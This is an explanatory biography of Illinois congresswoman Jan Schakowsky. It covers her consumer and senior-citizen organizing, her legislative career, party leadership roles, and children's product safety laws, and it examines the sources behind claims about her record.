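# Jan Schakowsky: from Illinois consumer organizer to senior House Energy and Commerce Democrat

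## Consumer and senior-citizen organizing, 1969–1990

Jan Schakowsky (born 1944) is a Democratic politician from Illinois. She entered the Illinois House of Representatives in 1991 and has represented the state's 9th congressional district, on Chicago's North Side and in the suburbs beyond it, since January 1999. On 5 May 2025 she announced that she would not run again, and her term ends in January 2027. She did much of her work in Congress through the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles consumer protection, energy, communications, and much of health policy and technology law.

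Each congressional committee and subcommittee has a chair from the majority party, who sets its agenda. The ranking member leads the minority party's members but cannot set the agenda. Schakowsky served as a chief deputy whip for the House Democrats, a post that involves helping party leaders count and gather votes. Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. For example, if Congress passes a weak privacy act that preempts state law, a stronger Illinois act stops applying.

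Schakowsky's public career began in a grocery store, and she spent two decades as an organizer before entering elected office. She grew up in Rogers Park, on Chicago's far North Side, earned a degree in elementary education from the University of Illinois in 1965 and briefly taught school, according to *Jan Schakowsky*, a short biography from the Boston broadcaster WGBH.

### The food-dating campaign

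In 1969 most packaged food in American stores already carried a date, but in a closed code that store staff could read and shoppers could not. McGown's *A Study of Open Code Dating in Grocery Retailing in Dallas County* (1974) listed five kinds of code, all of which took a key to read: numbers, letters, a mix of the two, lines or notches on the label, and colors. Stores used the codes to rotate their stock, and many codes also recorded the plant and the shift, as Eileen Taylor of the US Department of Agriculture explained in a 1972 talk, *Unit Pricing and Open Dating Today and Tomorrow*.

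Parts of the industry also preferred that customers not understand the date codes. The alternative, open dating, meant printing a date that shoppers could read, such as the last day for sale. McGown quotes Clarence Adamy, president of the National Association of Food Chains, who predicted in 1970 that shoppers who understood the codes would "tend to buy only the freshest products" and leave the rest to spoil.

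Schakowsky was then at home in the Chicago suburbs with two young children. She and five other women wanted to know how old their food was, and she described what they did to Brand (2003), in *The Hill Profile — Rep. Jan Schakowsky (D-Ill.)*. They asked stock clerks and store managers what the symbols meant until they had cracked the codes. They put the answers in a code book and sold 25,000 copies out of their basements. NBC's evening news program, the *Huntley-Brinkley Report*, featured them, and the president of one food company accused them of being communists. By her own account they knew nothing about public relations or organizing when they began. (Brand has the women puzzling over "bar codes", which is an anachronism. Supermarket News, the trade paper, dates the industry's choice of a standard bar code to 1973.)

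A second account comes from other members of the group. The labor historian Emily Twarog interviewed several of them for her book *Politics of the Pantry*, and three spoke at its launch in 2017. WWHP's *Politics of the Pantry*, a report on the launch by the Working Women's History Project in Chicago, starts the story with Lynn Heidt, who found sour, out-of-date milk at a National Tea grocery store. It includes Schakowsky among the women who found each other afterwards. The code book sold nationwide for 50 cents, so 25,000 copies would have brought in about $12,500.

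This version is also rougher than the one Schakowsky gave Brand. The women protested at stores and spoiled out-of-date food so nobody could sell it. Buying a share in National Tea got them into a shareholders' meeting, where they shouted questions at the company's president. National Tea hired a major law firm to investigate them and called two of the women's husbands to ask why they could not control their wives.

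The two accounts are broadly consistent, and the second relies on the memories of Schakowsky's friends rather than her own. It supports calling her a co-founder. WGBH says she established the group herself and calls it National Consumers Unite. The better-supported name is National Consumers United, which appears in Brand's interview along with her joke that it was "a very modest name for six people."

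### How much credit she is due

Readable dates spread in the following years, and the claims about Schakowsky's role grew with them. A press release from the Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky (2003) says she led the fight that put freshness dates on supermarket products. Brand writes that after the code book "freshness dates were born." The largest claim is in Jill Weinberg's encyclopedia entry, *Schakowsky, Janice D.*, which credits her with "a 1969 law requiring the printing of freshness dates on groceries."

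There was almost certainly no such law. The dates rule out a federal one. According to Taylor, one of the first open-dating bills in Congress came in April 1970, and in February 1972 she reported that Congress had still taken no action. She knew of more than 30 bills pending in state legislatures and two local ordinances, of which only New York City's was in effect. As late as 1974, McGown described a federal bill that was in committee.

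An Illinois date-labeling law is a little harder to rule out, because some states did have such rules. *The Dating Game* (Broad Leib, Ferro and colleagues, 2013), a study of date labels from Harvard's food law clinic and the Natural Resources Defense Council, reports that ten states had adopted open-dating rules for some classes of food by 1973. But *Illinois Date Labeling Regulations*, a guide from the food-waste nonprofit ReFED, finds that Illinois even now requires no date on any food, apart from a few items covered by a model food code, such as shellfish. A state law on the wording of date labels took effect in January 2024, but it only encourages companies to use uniform terms. In announcing it, the Illinois Senate Democratic Caucus said that Illinois had no food labeling laws at all. Illinois may once have had some narrow rule and dropped it, but a 1969 statute requiring dates on groceries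 in general is not plausible.

Stores instead adopted open dating voluntarily. Supermarket News credits Chicago's Jewel Food Stores with becoming, in 1970, the first major US chain to date its products storewide. By February 1972, Taylor had counted 60 chains with open dating.

Jewel's changes in 1970 look more like a general decision to court consumer-minded shoppers than a response to the women behind the 1969 code book. The women had targeted National Tea, and Jewel also introduced unit pricing (the price per ounce or pound) in all its stores that year. But the timing and place fit a connection, and a local chain would have had trouble missing a campaign that made national television.

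Others also pushed for readable dates on food. The April 1970 bill grew out of shopping trips by a local group in Washington, D.C., and the staff of Congressman Leonard Farbstein of New York, who found food on sale past its coded date. Esther Peterson, formerly President Johnson's adviser on consumer affairs, worked for the Giant Food chain in the 1970s, and Supermarket News credits her with winning the industry over on open dating, among other issues. Twarog's book places the Chicago women within a wave of housewives' protests between 1966 and 1973, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *New book explores housewives, food and consumer protests in 20th-century America*. Refrigerated dough had already carried readable dates for years.

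*Consumer Reports*, which McGown quotes, attributed the start of the trend to "pressure from consumer groups and newspaper articles" in 1972. That seems about right. National Consumers United was an early and inventive example of those groups, in the home city of the first big chain to convert.

### What shoppers did with the dates

*A Case Study of Food Dating in Selected Chicago Supermarkets* (Taylor, 1971) reported the results of a Department of Agriculture study of whether open dating worked at a Chicago chain. The study's preface, reproduced by the bookseller Blackwell's, indicates that the chain was Jewel. The chain had been printing the last day of sale on more than 100 products for several months and explaining it through newspaper advertisements and posters. Interviewers contacted 1,700 women shopping at 18 stores in low-, middle- and higher-income areas.

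Slightly more than half knew about the dates. The interviewers questioned 429 of the women in depth, and about two-thirds of those said they had used a date at least once, most often on bread or milk. Only 20 percent correctly understood the date as the last day of sale. Forty-five percent thought it referred to a past day, such as the day of packing or delivery, although every date in the program was in the future. Another 22 percent thought it marked the end of the food's usable life, and Taylor warned that people who acted on that belief would throw away a lot of good food.

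Jewel kept code books at the service desk of every store for products without open dates, but only nine of the 429 women had ever used one. The 1969 campaign's code book was a good protest, and 25,000 buyers was a lot for six women working from their basements. But hardly anyone will look up symbols during the weekly shopping, so the date on the package was more useful.

A small test also contradicted Adamy's prediction of waste. In Ohio the department followed seven stores that introduced open dates and two that did not. Losses from marked-down and discarded food fell in all nine. The likely cause is the daily record keeping that the experiment required, since losses fell even in the stores without dates, but the dates did not increase losses. Managers of the Chicago stores generally saw no disadvantages to the dates and found it easier to rotate their stock.

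Other shoppers had also run into the problem that set the women off. In McGown's 1973 survey of 232 consumers in Dallas County, 73 percent had bought spoiled food within the past year, most often dairy products, and 79 percent found freshness dates helpful. Schakowsky told Brand that on bad days in Congress she liked to stand in the dairy section of her grocery store and watch people look for the date on the milk.

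Broad Leib and colleagues argue that today's patchwork of "sell by" and "best before" labels still leads people to mistake a guide to quality for a safety warning and discard edible food, the problem Taylor worried about in 1972. They also cite a 1979 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which found "little or no benefit" from open dating in protecting people from microbes. How cold a store keeps its milk matters more than how long the milk has been there. The 2003 press release announcing that Schakowsky had joined the Congressional Food Safety Caucus therefore slightly miscategorizes the freshness dates when it mentions them, since they told shoppers something about freshness but not much about whether food would make them ill.

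### Illinois Public Action and the senior council

Schakowsky began organizing professionally in 1976, when she joined Illinois Public Action (also called the Illinois Public Action Council), a consumer-advocacy organization that Weinberg describes as the state's largest public interest group. She was its program director until 1985. Weinberg writes that she fought there for energy reform and stronger protection from toxic chemicals, but does not credit her with a particular law in either field.

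She then became executive director of the Illinois State Council of Senior Citizens, where she organized statewide around the costs older people faced: prescription drugs, taxes, and nursing home bills that could ruin a resident's spouse. She stayed until 1990, when she won her seat in the Illinois House. The episode people remember from those years took place on a Chicago street in August 1989, over a law meant to help the older people the council represented.

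### The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act

In 1988, Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled Americans, could leave patients with very large bills after a long illness. The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, which President Reagan signed that July, was meant to end this. Rosenblatt's *Medicare expansion riled affluent seniors in 1988* calls the act the biggest expansion of the program since its creation in 1965.

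The act's benefits were substantial. *The Last Time Congress Reformed Health Care* (Moffit 1994), a conservative Heritage Foundation report hostile to the law, lists unlimited hospital coverage each year, 150 days of skilled nursing care, unlimited hospice care, and a cap on each patient's out-of-pocket spending for doctors' services, set at $1,370 in 1990. The act also added coverage for mammography and, from 1991, help with prescription drugs. It required states to pay the Medicare premiums and deductibles of millions of low-income elderly and disabled people.

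The trouble was in the financing. For the first time, the people who received new Medicare benefits would pay their whole cost, as the Los Angeles Times' *Democrats Seek to Stem Protests of Hike on Elderly Affluent* reported in December 1988. There were two main charges:

- A higher monthly premium for beneficiaries generally, up by $4 in 1989 and by $10.20 in 1993. This would raise 37 percent of the money.
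- A surtax on the roughly 40 percent of beneficiaries who owed federal income tax. This would raise the other 63 percent.

The surtax was 15 percent of a person's income tax bill in 1989, rising to 28 percent by 1993. The first-year maximum was $800 for a single person and $1,600 for a couple. A retired widow who owed $2,000 in income tax in 1989 would have paid another $300, plus $48 in premiums. One who owed no income tax would have paid only the $48.

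Dan Rostenkowski, the Chicago Democrat who chaired the tax-writing House Ways and Means Committee and was the law's chief defender, estimated the average surtax at $285 for 1989, while a Republican congressman who wanted repeal estimated it at $355.

Opponents had stronger arguments than reluctance to pay. Many retirees already had similar coverage through a former employer, and Moffit stresses that the law made them buy it again. Some would have paid much more in surtax than their new benefits were worth. The surtax also started two years before the drug benefit. Before that benefit had paid for any prescriptions, the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of its annual cost rose from $5.7 billion to $11.8 billion in twelve months.

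### The protest of 17 August 1989

On that Thursday morning, Rostenkowski was at a senior citizens' center in his district to defend the law. Protesters were waiting, and he refused to talk with them. According to the next day's *Chicago Tribune*, quoted by Moffit, the crowd booed him and chased him down the street. One protester, Leona Kozien, ended up draped over the hood of his car. Rostenkowski left on foot, cut through a gas station, sprinted and got back to the car a few minutes later. He told the *Tribune*, "These people don't understand what the government is trying to do for them." Television stations across the country showed the pictures.

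According to National Journal's *Remember 'Catastrophic'* (2002), Schakowsky, as director of the senior council, helped organize the protest at which seniors chased Rostenkowski. But Taxpayers United of America, a Chicago anti-tax group, claimed in a release for the 25th anniversary that those seniors were its own members and numbered 250.

Neither version dates from the time, and the *Tribune* passage that Moffit quotes mentions only "a group of senior citizens." National Journal is the stronger source because it is a news magazine with no stake in the matter, though it may well have got the information from Schakowsky, whom it interviewed. The Taxpayers United release is self-publicity and careless, describing the surtax both as falling on 40 percent of the elderly and as a tax on all of them. Still, both claims could be true. A crowd of 250 could have included members of both groups, and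 "helped to organize" allows for other organizers. Most likely, a progressive seniors' organization and an anti-tax group both protested the same law, one because it thought the plan was a bad deal for its members and the other because it opposed the tax.

Congress repealed most of the act before the end of the year. Schakowsky called the protest "pivotal" because seeing Rostenkowski confronted in his own district made every member feel vulnerable. National Journal also calls it a turning point. Taxpayers United treats repeal as the direct result of the protests, but this leaves out the opposition that had built over the previous year. Members of Congress had introduced bills to make the program voluntary in September 1988. That December, Harris Fawell, an Illinois Republican, was gathering opponents to plan for repeal, and by early 1989 drug companies were helping to stir up the opposition.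 The repeal movement was already winning when the chase showed members the kind of confrontation they could face at home.

The law's defenders never accepted that repeal helped older people in general. Rostenkowski had called the act "a hell of a bargain," and the figures supported him for most beneficiaries. About 60 percent would have paid only the higher premium for protection against a ruinous illness, and the poorest would have paid little or nothing. The surtax fell most heavily on better-off people, who often had other insurance. Repeal returned money to them and took coverage away from people who had no substitute for it. Henry Waxman of California, one of the few House members to vote against repeal, conceded that seniors faced heavy cost sharing but thought the trade worth making: "you have to achieve what you can." John Rother of AARP, the large retirees' organization, still supported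 the program in 2002 and regretted only that its advocates had been slow to answer the critics.

The drug benefit was the most serious loss from the repeal. Thirteen years later, Medicare still did not cover ordinary prescriptions, and Schakowsky, by then in Congress, was among those campaigning to make drugs affordable for seniors. She had no regrets about opposing the plan in 1989. "This was a lousy plan," she told National Journal. "And the seniors knew it."

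## State legislator, congresswoman and party leader

Schakowsky first ran for office in 1986, while she was still directing the senior council. She ran for one of the seven suburban seats on the Cook County Board of Commissioners, which governs the county that includes Chicago. Seven of the eight candidates in the Democratic primary advanced to the general election, and she came second with 72,315 votes. In November the Republicans won all seven seats. Schakowsky finished ninth of fourteen candidates, about 30,000 votes behind the winner with the fewest votes.

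Four years later she ran for an open Illinois House seat in the friendlier 4th district, around Evanston. She beat Jonathan Baum in the Democratic primary by 7,454 votes to 6,192, then beat Joan Barr, Evanston's Republican mayor, in the general election by 17,072 to 9,777. Redistricting moved her to the 18th district in 1992. She had no primary opponent there in three elections and won at least 78 percent of the vote each November.

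### Eight years in the Illinois House

Schakowsky served in the state House from January 1991 to the end of 1998. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Jan Schakowsky*, which relies on information from her office, she chaired the Labor and Commerce Committee, sat on committees for health care and electricity deregulation, and served as a Democratic floor leader, helping to manage the party's side in debate. Democrats lost the House majority to Republicans and regained it during her tenure. In January 1998 they held it by only 60 seats to 58, according to Wheeler's *It's lights, camera, action on Campaign '98*.

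The biography credits her with sponsoring and passing bills that strengthened the state's Hate Crimes Act and its protections for nursing home residents, and others that increased support for libraries, day care centers and home-delivered meals. It also credits her with a bill giving parents time off work for school conferences. Illinois law now allows up to eight hours of such leave in a school year. The idea was before the Illinois House of Representatives by 24 June 1992, when the clerk read out Senate Bill 2118, "in relation to school conference and activity leave," according to the House's *Transcription Debate* (1992). The clerk gave only the bill's number and title, so the entry doesn't confirm that she had a part in it.

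Schakowsky reportedly passed "the first bill in the nation guaranteeing homeless people the right to vote." The law, Public Act 87-1241, took effect on 23 December 1992. Its central rule counts a homeless person's mailing address as their residence for voting, according to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly. The address can be a shelter, a day shelter or a private home. Election officials may limit where homeless people register and which registrars may sign them up, and the law gives homeless people no other benefit.

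A homeless person needed two forms of identification and a mailing address to register. The voter then had to confirm the registration by returning a prepaid postcard 45 days before each election, according to The Seattle Times' *Illinois Makes Voting Easier For Homeless People* (1992). This was a fairly demanding condition for someone who moved between shelters.

The Illinois law guaranteeing homeless people the right to vote was probably the first state statute of its kind, though not the first guarantee of that right. Advocates for homeless people called it the first such law, and the Los Angeles Times' *Law in Illinois Gives Homeless Right to Vote* reported that four other states had considered similar laws and failed to pass them. But homeless people in several states could already vote under court orders or written policies. A federal court had ruled in 1984 that New York could not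 refuse to register people because they lived on the street, and Chicago had allowed homeless residents to vote since 1986 under a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. The evidence that Schakowsky sponsored the law is her office's own statement, though there is no particular reason to doubt it.

The results of the Chicago decree give some idea of how much the law could achieve. Advocates estimated that the city had 40,000 homeless people, and a lawyer for its election board said that 350 had registered in six years, a tiny share even allowing for children and others who could not vote. Officials blamed a lack of publicity. The new law extended Chicago's system to the rest of Illinois, which removed a legal obstacle there but did little about the problem that had kept registration low in Chicago.

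### The 1998 primary

Sidney Yates had represented the 9th congressional district since 1949, apart from one term he gave up to run for the Senate. Schakowsky had been ready to run for his seat in 1992, 1994 and 1996 if he retired. Waiting was sensible, because Yates had easily beaten a challenger in 1990. That challenger, Chicago alderman Edwin Eisendrath, had hinted that Yates was too old, and his campaign sent out a mailing that gave Yates's age as 90 when he was 80.

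When Yates finally announced that he would leave, the race to succeed him would effectively be decided in the March 1998 Democratic primary. The district ran along Chicago's northern lakefront and into Evanston and Skokie, and was among the most liberal in the state. Wheeler called the Democratic nomination there "tantamount to election."

Schakowsky had two serious opponents. Howard Carroll was a long-serving state senator whose base was on the far North Side. J.B. Pritzker, then 33, was a financier and heir to the Hyatt hotel fortune who became governor of Illinois two decades later. All three were Jewish, and JTA, the Jewish news agency, noted that people had called the district a "Jewish seat."

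Ylisela wrote in *Old Sid is looking better than ever in the 9th District race* that the candidates' politics barely differed, since they all shared Yates's basic liberal agenda. The *Chicago Tribune* saw a larger difference, placing Schakowsky to the left of two somewhat more moderate men who may have been competing for the same voters. She campaigned on equal rights for women, minorities and gay people, protections for union workers, and national health care reform. Both descriptions can be right, because any of the candidates would have suited a voter who wanted a reliable Democratic vote in Congress, but voters who wanted an activist had a reason to prefer Schakowsky.

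The candidates had few policy differences to argue about, so the campaign turned personal. Pritzker attacked Carroll for taking money from the American Muslim Council, which he said had connections with Hamas. Ylisela called this "a pretty goofy charge," given Carroll's long ties to the Jewish community. Schakowsky accused Pritzker of faxing anonymous attacks around the district and asked both men to sign a clean-campaign pledge, but they declined.

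Ylisela suspected that they wanted to keep open an attack involving Schakowsky's husband, Robert Creamer. He had resigned in 1997 as head of Citizen Action of Illinois, a consumer group, over an alleged check-kiting scheme, which means writing checks against money that is not in the account. In 2005 he pleaded guilty to bank fraud and a withholding-tax offense and served five months in prison. Schakowsky had sat on the group's board and signed tax filings with him. Prosecutors did not accuse her of wrongdoing, and the judge found that nobody had suffered out-of-pocket losses.

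Pritzker spent nearly $1 million of his own money, about half of it on television advertising. Schakowsky had no fortune, so she raised money by phone. She told Brand that she spent 25 hours a week making calls and cold-called almost every female partner in a Chicago law firm. She argued that the state's House delegation needed at least one woman. The delegation had been all male since Cardiss Collins retired in 1996, according to Eckert and Meinert's *The four Freshmen*.

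| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Jan Schakowsky | 31,443 | 45.1% |
| Howard Carroll | 23,963 | 34.4% |
| J.B. Pritzker | 14,256 | 20.5% |

Personal wealth clearly did not decide the race. Pritzker's own contribution came to roughly $70 for every vote he received, and he finished last.

The split between Carroll and Pritzker is a more plausible explanation, since together they received almost 6,800 more votes than Schakowsky. But if Pritzker had stayed out and the same people had voted, she would have needed only about 3,400 of his 14,256 votes, or 24 percent, to win a majority, while Carroll would have needed about three-quarters of them. Pritzker's supporters might have favored Carroll that heavily if they were mostly moderates, but some were presumably drawn to a newcomer and had little interest in a veteran state senator. Schakowsky would probably have won a two-way race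 too, though less comfortably.

There is better evidence that her fundraising was part of the explanation. It let her compete in an expensive primary, and her later results for the party make her account of the calls easy to believe. The appeal to elect a woman clearly gave her an argument to make to donors, but it is much harder to know how many voters it persuaded without a poll of who chose her and why. Her years as an organizer must have helped in a primary with fewer than 70,000 voters, but their effect cannot be separated from that of her other advantages.

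In November she beat the Republican, Herbert Sohn, by 74.6 percent to 23.1 percent. She then won thirteen re-elections with 66 to 76 percent of the vote. The Daily Herald's *Schakowsky cruises to primary victory* reported that she faced no challenger from her own party until 2008.

### Rising in the House

Schakowsky entered the House in January 1999 with health care, consumer protection and the environment as her priorities. She already supported extending Medicare to all Americans. She agreed with Yates on policy, and told Eckert and Meinert, "If people want to call that liberal, it's OK with me." She also promised to take on the Immigration and Naturalization Service, because Yates's office received more requests for help with immigration than with any other issue.

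She first served on the Banking and Financial Services Committee and the Government Reform Committee, and her fellow newcomers chose her as freshman whip. After a gunman attacked Jewish, Black and Asian people in Illinois and Indiana in July 1999, including some of her constituents, the House passed her measure condemning the attacks. She also continued her consumer work by proposing bills against ATM surcharges and predatory lending.

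She rose mainly by helping other Democrats win. In the 2002 election cycle she raised about $1 million for the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, the party's campaign arm for House races. She also headed its Women LEAD program, which raised about $25 million for women candidates during her first term in charge, according to Brand. That figure is the program's total, not the amount she raised personally. The candidates she helped did not always win. Lauren Beth Gash, an Illinois candidate she strongly supported, narrowly lost to Mark Kirk in 2000.

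A new campaign finance law would make fundraising harder because it banned "soft money," the unlimited contributions that parties had collected outside federal limits. Schakowsky expected to depend on smaller donors and thought Women LEAD was suited to finding them. At a party retreat in February 2003, House Democratic women raised $225,000 for the program.

Schakowsky supported Nancy Pelosi of California in her successful races for Democratic whip in 2001 and party leader in 2002. After the second win, Pelosi insisted that Schakowsky stay on at Women LEAD. By May 2003 Schakowsky was a chief deputy whip and had a seat on the Energy and Commerce Committee. Pelosi later put her on the House Intelligence Committee. Schakowsky also joined the party's Steering and Policy Committee, which helps assign Democrats to committees.

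Schakowsky also built relationships with more conservative Democrats and befriended Dan Burton, an Indiana Republican known for his aggressive investigations of the Clinton administration. They found they both wanted more open government and cared about children's issues. Burton told Brand that many of his colleagues were "pretty rigid" and that she understood the need to work together. The friendship surprised some of her supporters.

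She stayed on the party's left, opposing the Iraq War and helping found the Out-of-Iraq Caucus. The Congressional Progressive Caucus, the main organization of left-wing House Democrats, elected her a vice chair in December 2016 and gave her an at-large seat on its executive board in December 2020. She became senior chief deputy whip in January 2019, twenty years after entering the House.

The whip posts brought her into leadership meetings, but party leaders fill them by appointment. The posts gave her influence over how the party gathered votes and much less over what it put to a vote. For most of her career the Democrats could not set the House agenda, because they held the majority in only eight of her first 26 years, from 2007 to 2011 and from 2019 to 2023. In 2003 she told Brand, "Most often our victories are measured in having maintained the status quo."

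### The posts she did not get

In early 2006 Schakowsky ran for vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus, a leadership post that its members elect. The position opened when Robert Menendez left for the Senate and James Clyburn moved up to replace him as caucus chair. Her opponents were Joseph Crowley of New York and John Larson of Connecticut. She finished third on the first ballot and dropped out of the running, and Larson beat Crowley on the second.

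The race took place amid a rivalry between Pelosi and her deputy, Steny Hoyer. Schakowsky was close to Pelosi and Crowley to Hoyer, so Larson was well placed to attract votes from members who wanted neither side to win. The guilty plea by Schakowsky's husband about five months earlier probably hurt her chances too. Members vote by secret ballot, however, so any explanation of her loss is partly guesswork. Her alliance with Pelosi had brought her appointments, but it was not enough to win her this election.

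When Barack Obama won the presidency in November 2008, leaving his Senate seat vacant, Schakowsky quickly said she was interested in succeeding him. She had supported Obama since before he won the 2004 Senate primary. Governor Rod Blagojevich, who had the power to appoint a replacement, was reportedly considering her and at least six others.

On 9 December federal agents arrested Blagojevich on charges that included trying to sell the appointment. Schakowsky then said she was interested in running if the state held a special election. Blagojevich instead appointed Roland Burris, a former state attorney general, at the end of the month. She also considered running in the regular 2010 Senate election, but announced in June 2009 that she would stay in the House.

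### The 2010 deficit commission

In 2010 Pelosi, by then Speaker of the House, appointed her to the National Commission on Fiscal Responsibility and Reform, an 18-member panel President Obama had created to find ways of reducing the federal deficit. Its goals were to balance the budget, excluding interest payments, by 2015 and to improve the government's finances over the longer term. A plan needed 14 votes to become the commission's formal recommendation.

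The co-chairs were Erskine Bowles, a Democrat who had been President Clinton's chief of staff, and Alan Simpson, a former Republican senator. They published a draft that November, and Schakowsky released her own plan within a week. Her plan aimed to cut the 2015 deficit by more than $400 billion, including about $110 billion from military spending. Much of the rest came from higher taxes on corporations and investment income. She also proposed a public health insurance option. Her plan left Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid benefits unchanged and raised money for Social Security by taxing more of high earners' wages.

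The co-chairs' final plan would have cut deficits by nearly $4 trillion through 2020 with spending cuts and new revenue. It would also have gradually raised Social Security's full retirement age from 67 under existing law to 69 by about 2075, and slowed benefit growth for middle and higher earners.

Schakowsky objected to asking people who depended on these programs to reduce a deficit they had not caused, especially when income was so concentrated at the top. Raising the retirement age effectively cuts benefits, and it is hardest on people whose jobs wear them out.

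The case for the commission's plan was stronger than her criticism suggests. Social Security's trustees projected in 2010 that its trust fund would run out in 2037, after which it could legally pay only about 78 percent of scheduled benefits. Leaving the program alone therefore meant a large cut later for rich and poor alike. The co-chairs' version would have raised the minimum benefit for low-paid workers and, like her plan, taxed more high wages. It was also more likely to attract the Republican votes that any lasting agreement would need. Illinois senator Richard Durbin, a fellow liberal, voted for it because he thought the government could not go on borrowing about 40 cents of every dollar it spent.

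Her plan showed that the 2015 target was reachable without reducing benefits. The tax increases it required had almost no chance of passing, particularly after Republicans won the House that November, but the plan was still quite an effective answer to the claim that benefit cuts were unavoidable.

When the commission voted on 3 December 2010, eleven members supported the co-chairs' plan, three fewer than it needed, and seven opposed it. Schakowsky was in the minority but got the outcome she wanted with help from conservatives such as Paul Ryan, who objected to the plan for very different reasons. In March 2012, the House rejected a budget modeled on the plan by 382 votes to 38.

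She continued to work on taxes, and in 2011 she introduced the Fairness in Taxation Act, which would have added tax brackets starting at 45 percent on income above $1 million and reaching 49 percent above $1 billion. She expected it to raise more than $78 billion in its first year, but it did not become law. In 2023, while still a chief deputy whip, she was one of 46 House Democrats who voted against the Fiscal Responsibility Act, which her party's leaders supported. The act, an agreement between President Biden and House Republicans, suspended the debt limit in return for spending restraints.

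## Consumer safety, privacy and AI on the Energy and Commerce Committee

Schakowsky did most of her consumer work in Congress on one Energy and Commerce subcommittee. It oversees the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which sets and enforces safety rules for household products. It is called "the consumer subcommittee" here because its official name has changed so often.

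She was already its ranking member in March 2006, according to a statement from her office. When Democrats took over the House the next year, she became vice chair under Bobby Rush, another Chicago Democrat.

| Period | Her post | Subcommittee's official name | House majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| By March 2006 | Ranking member | Commerce, Trade, and Consumer Protection | Republican |
| From 2007 | Vice chair | Commerce, Trade, and Consumer Protection | Democratic |
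| 2013–2018 | Ranking member | Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade; later Digital Commerce and Consumer Protection | Republican |
| 2019–January 2023 | Chair | Consumer Protection and Commerce | Democratic |
| From early 2023 | Ranking member | Innovation, Data, and Commerce; later Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade | Republican |

In every post but chair, she needed someone else to move her bills.

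### The 2008 product safety law

In July 2003, with Republicans in control, Schakowsky reintroduced a bill to make the Consumer Product Safety Commission set mandatory safety standards for cribs, high chairs and other infant products. An independent tester would have had to certify each product before stores could sell it. She announced the bill again in 2006. It got a subcommittee hearing in May 2007, after Republicans lost the majority, as the Women's Congressional Policy Institute reported.

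Her second bill, with Michigan Republican Fred Upton, dealt with recalls. They named it after Danny Keysar, a 16-month-old boy who died in May 1998 when a portable crib collapsed at his day care center and strangled him. The manufacturer had recalled the crib five years earlier. State inspectors had visited the center the week before, but their job did not include checking for recalled products. Schakowsky told the story in the October 2007 House debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Danny Keysar Child Product Safety Notification Act* (2007). Cribs of the same model had killed four children before Danny, and one killed another child three months after he died. His parents founded Kids in Danger, a Chicago nonprofit that campaigns for safer children's products.

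Recalls depended on the news media to reach owners, and Schakowsky cited an estimate that CPSC recalls were only 16 percent effective. Under the bill, each crib, stroller or high chair would come with a postage-paid registration card. Parents could mail it in or register online. The manufacturer would have to keep their details for at least six years and contact them about any recall, but could not use the details for marketing.

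Cliff Stearns, the Florida Republican who led his party's side of the debate, supported the bill but pointed out that families give cribs to friends and sell them at yard sales, and no card would reach the new owners. For them, the bill required a permanent label with the manufacturer, model and date, which they could check against recall lists. The label was a weaker remedy because, like the 1969 code book, it depended on people looking something up.

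The main ideas of both bills went into the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which President Bush signed on 14 August 2008. The House had passed the final version by 424 votes to 1. Among other changes, the act:

- restricted lead in children's products and phthalates, a group of chemicals that soften plastic, in toys
- required independent testing of certain children's products and tracking labels on them
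- made safety standards for toys and durable nursery products mandatory
- required registration cards for durable nursery products

It also strengthened the CPSC, whose staff and resources had shrunk considerably since its creation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008*.

Schakowsky has a solid claim to the nursery product standards, the testing of those products and the registration cards, because her earlier bills contained all three. Her office's *Schakowsky Statement on Toy Safety Bill Becoming Law* (2008) also credits her with the mandatory toy standards. Her later and more reliable account, *Children's Product Safety*, lists only the nursery provisions and the cards as hers.

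The Democratic majority clearly helped, since Schakowsky's standards bill had made no progress for years. The timing helped too. About two weeks before the October 2007 debate, the CPSC had recalled almost a million cribs, its largest recall of full-size cribs up to then. After that, few members of either party would have wanted to vote against safer cribs.

The CPSC later banned drop-side cribs under the act. Schakowsky's office links the cribs to more than 30 infant deaths. The ban is stronger evidence that the act worked than any count of recalls, because recalls can rise when products become more dangerous or when the agency gets better at catching them.

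### The Affordable Care Act

Democrats used the same majority to pass the Affordable Care Act in 2010. Schakowsky had a say in the House's 2009 health care bill as a member of Energy and Commerce, one of three House committees that drafted it. But the main text that became law was the Senate's, which the House approved on 21 March 2010 by 219 votes to 212, with Schakowsky voting yes. Her committee seat does not show that she wrote any particular provision. The law left out a public insurance option, which she included in her own deficit plan that November.

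### The Safe Sleep for Babies Act

Schakowsky's bills moved much faster once she was chair. On 10 June 2019 she introduced the Safe Cribs Act, which would have banned the padded bumpers that parents fasten around the inside of a crib. The subcommittee held a hearing three days later and approved the bill on 10 July, and the full committee approved it a week later.

Tony Cárdenas, a California Democrat, had introduced a bill on the same day as hers to ban inclined sleepers, which hold a baby at an angle. A version of his bill passed the House in 2019 but not the Senate, according to Consumer Reports' *Congress should pass ‘lifesaving’ Safe Sleep for Babies Act*. In 2021 he and Schakowsky introduced a bill that banned both inclined sleepers and bumpers. Cárdenas was its lead sponsor, but the part on bumpers was largely Schakowsky's and defined them in the same words as her 2019 bill.

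A baby's airway can become blocked in an inclined sleeper. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the chair of Energy and Commerce, told the House that the sleepers had been linked to at least 94 infant deaths by June 2021 (Congressional Record, *Safe Sleep for Babies Act of 2021*, 2021). An independent expert working for the CPSC had found serious dangers in every sleep product with an incline above ten degrees, and the bill set its limit at that angle.

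Bumpers can suffocate, strangle or trap a baby. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Safe Cribs Act of 2019* (2019), the committee's report on Schakowsky's bill, gives several counts of the deaths:

| Source of the count | Period | Deaths |
|---|---|---:|
| CPSC data on suffocation attributed to bumpers | 2006–2012 | 23 |
| Study in the *Journal of Pediatrics* | 1985–2012 | 48 |
| Fatal incidents reported to the CPSC | January 1990–March 2016 | 107 |

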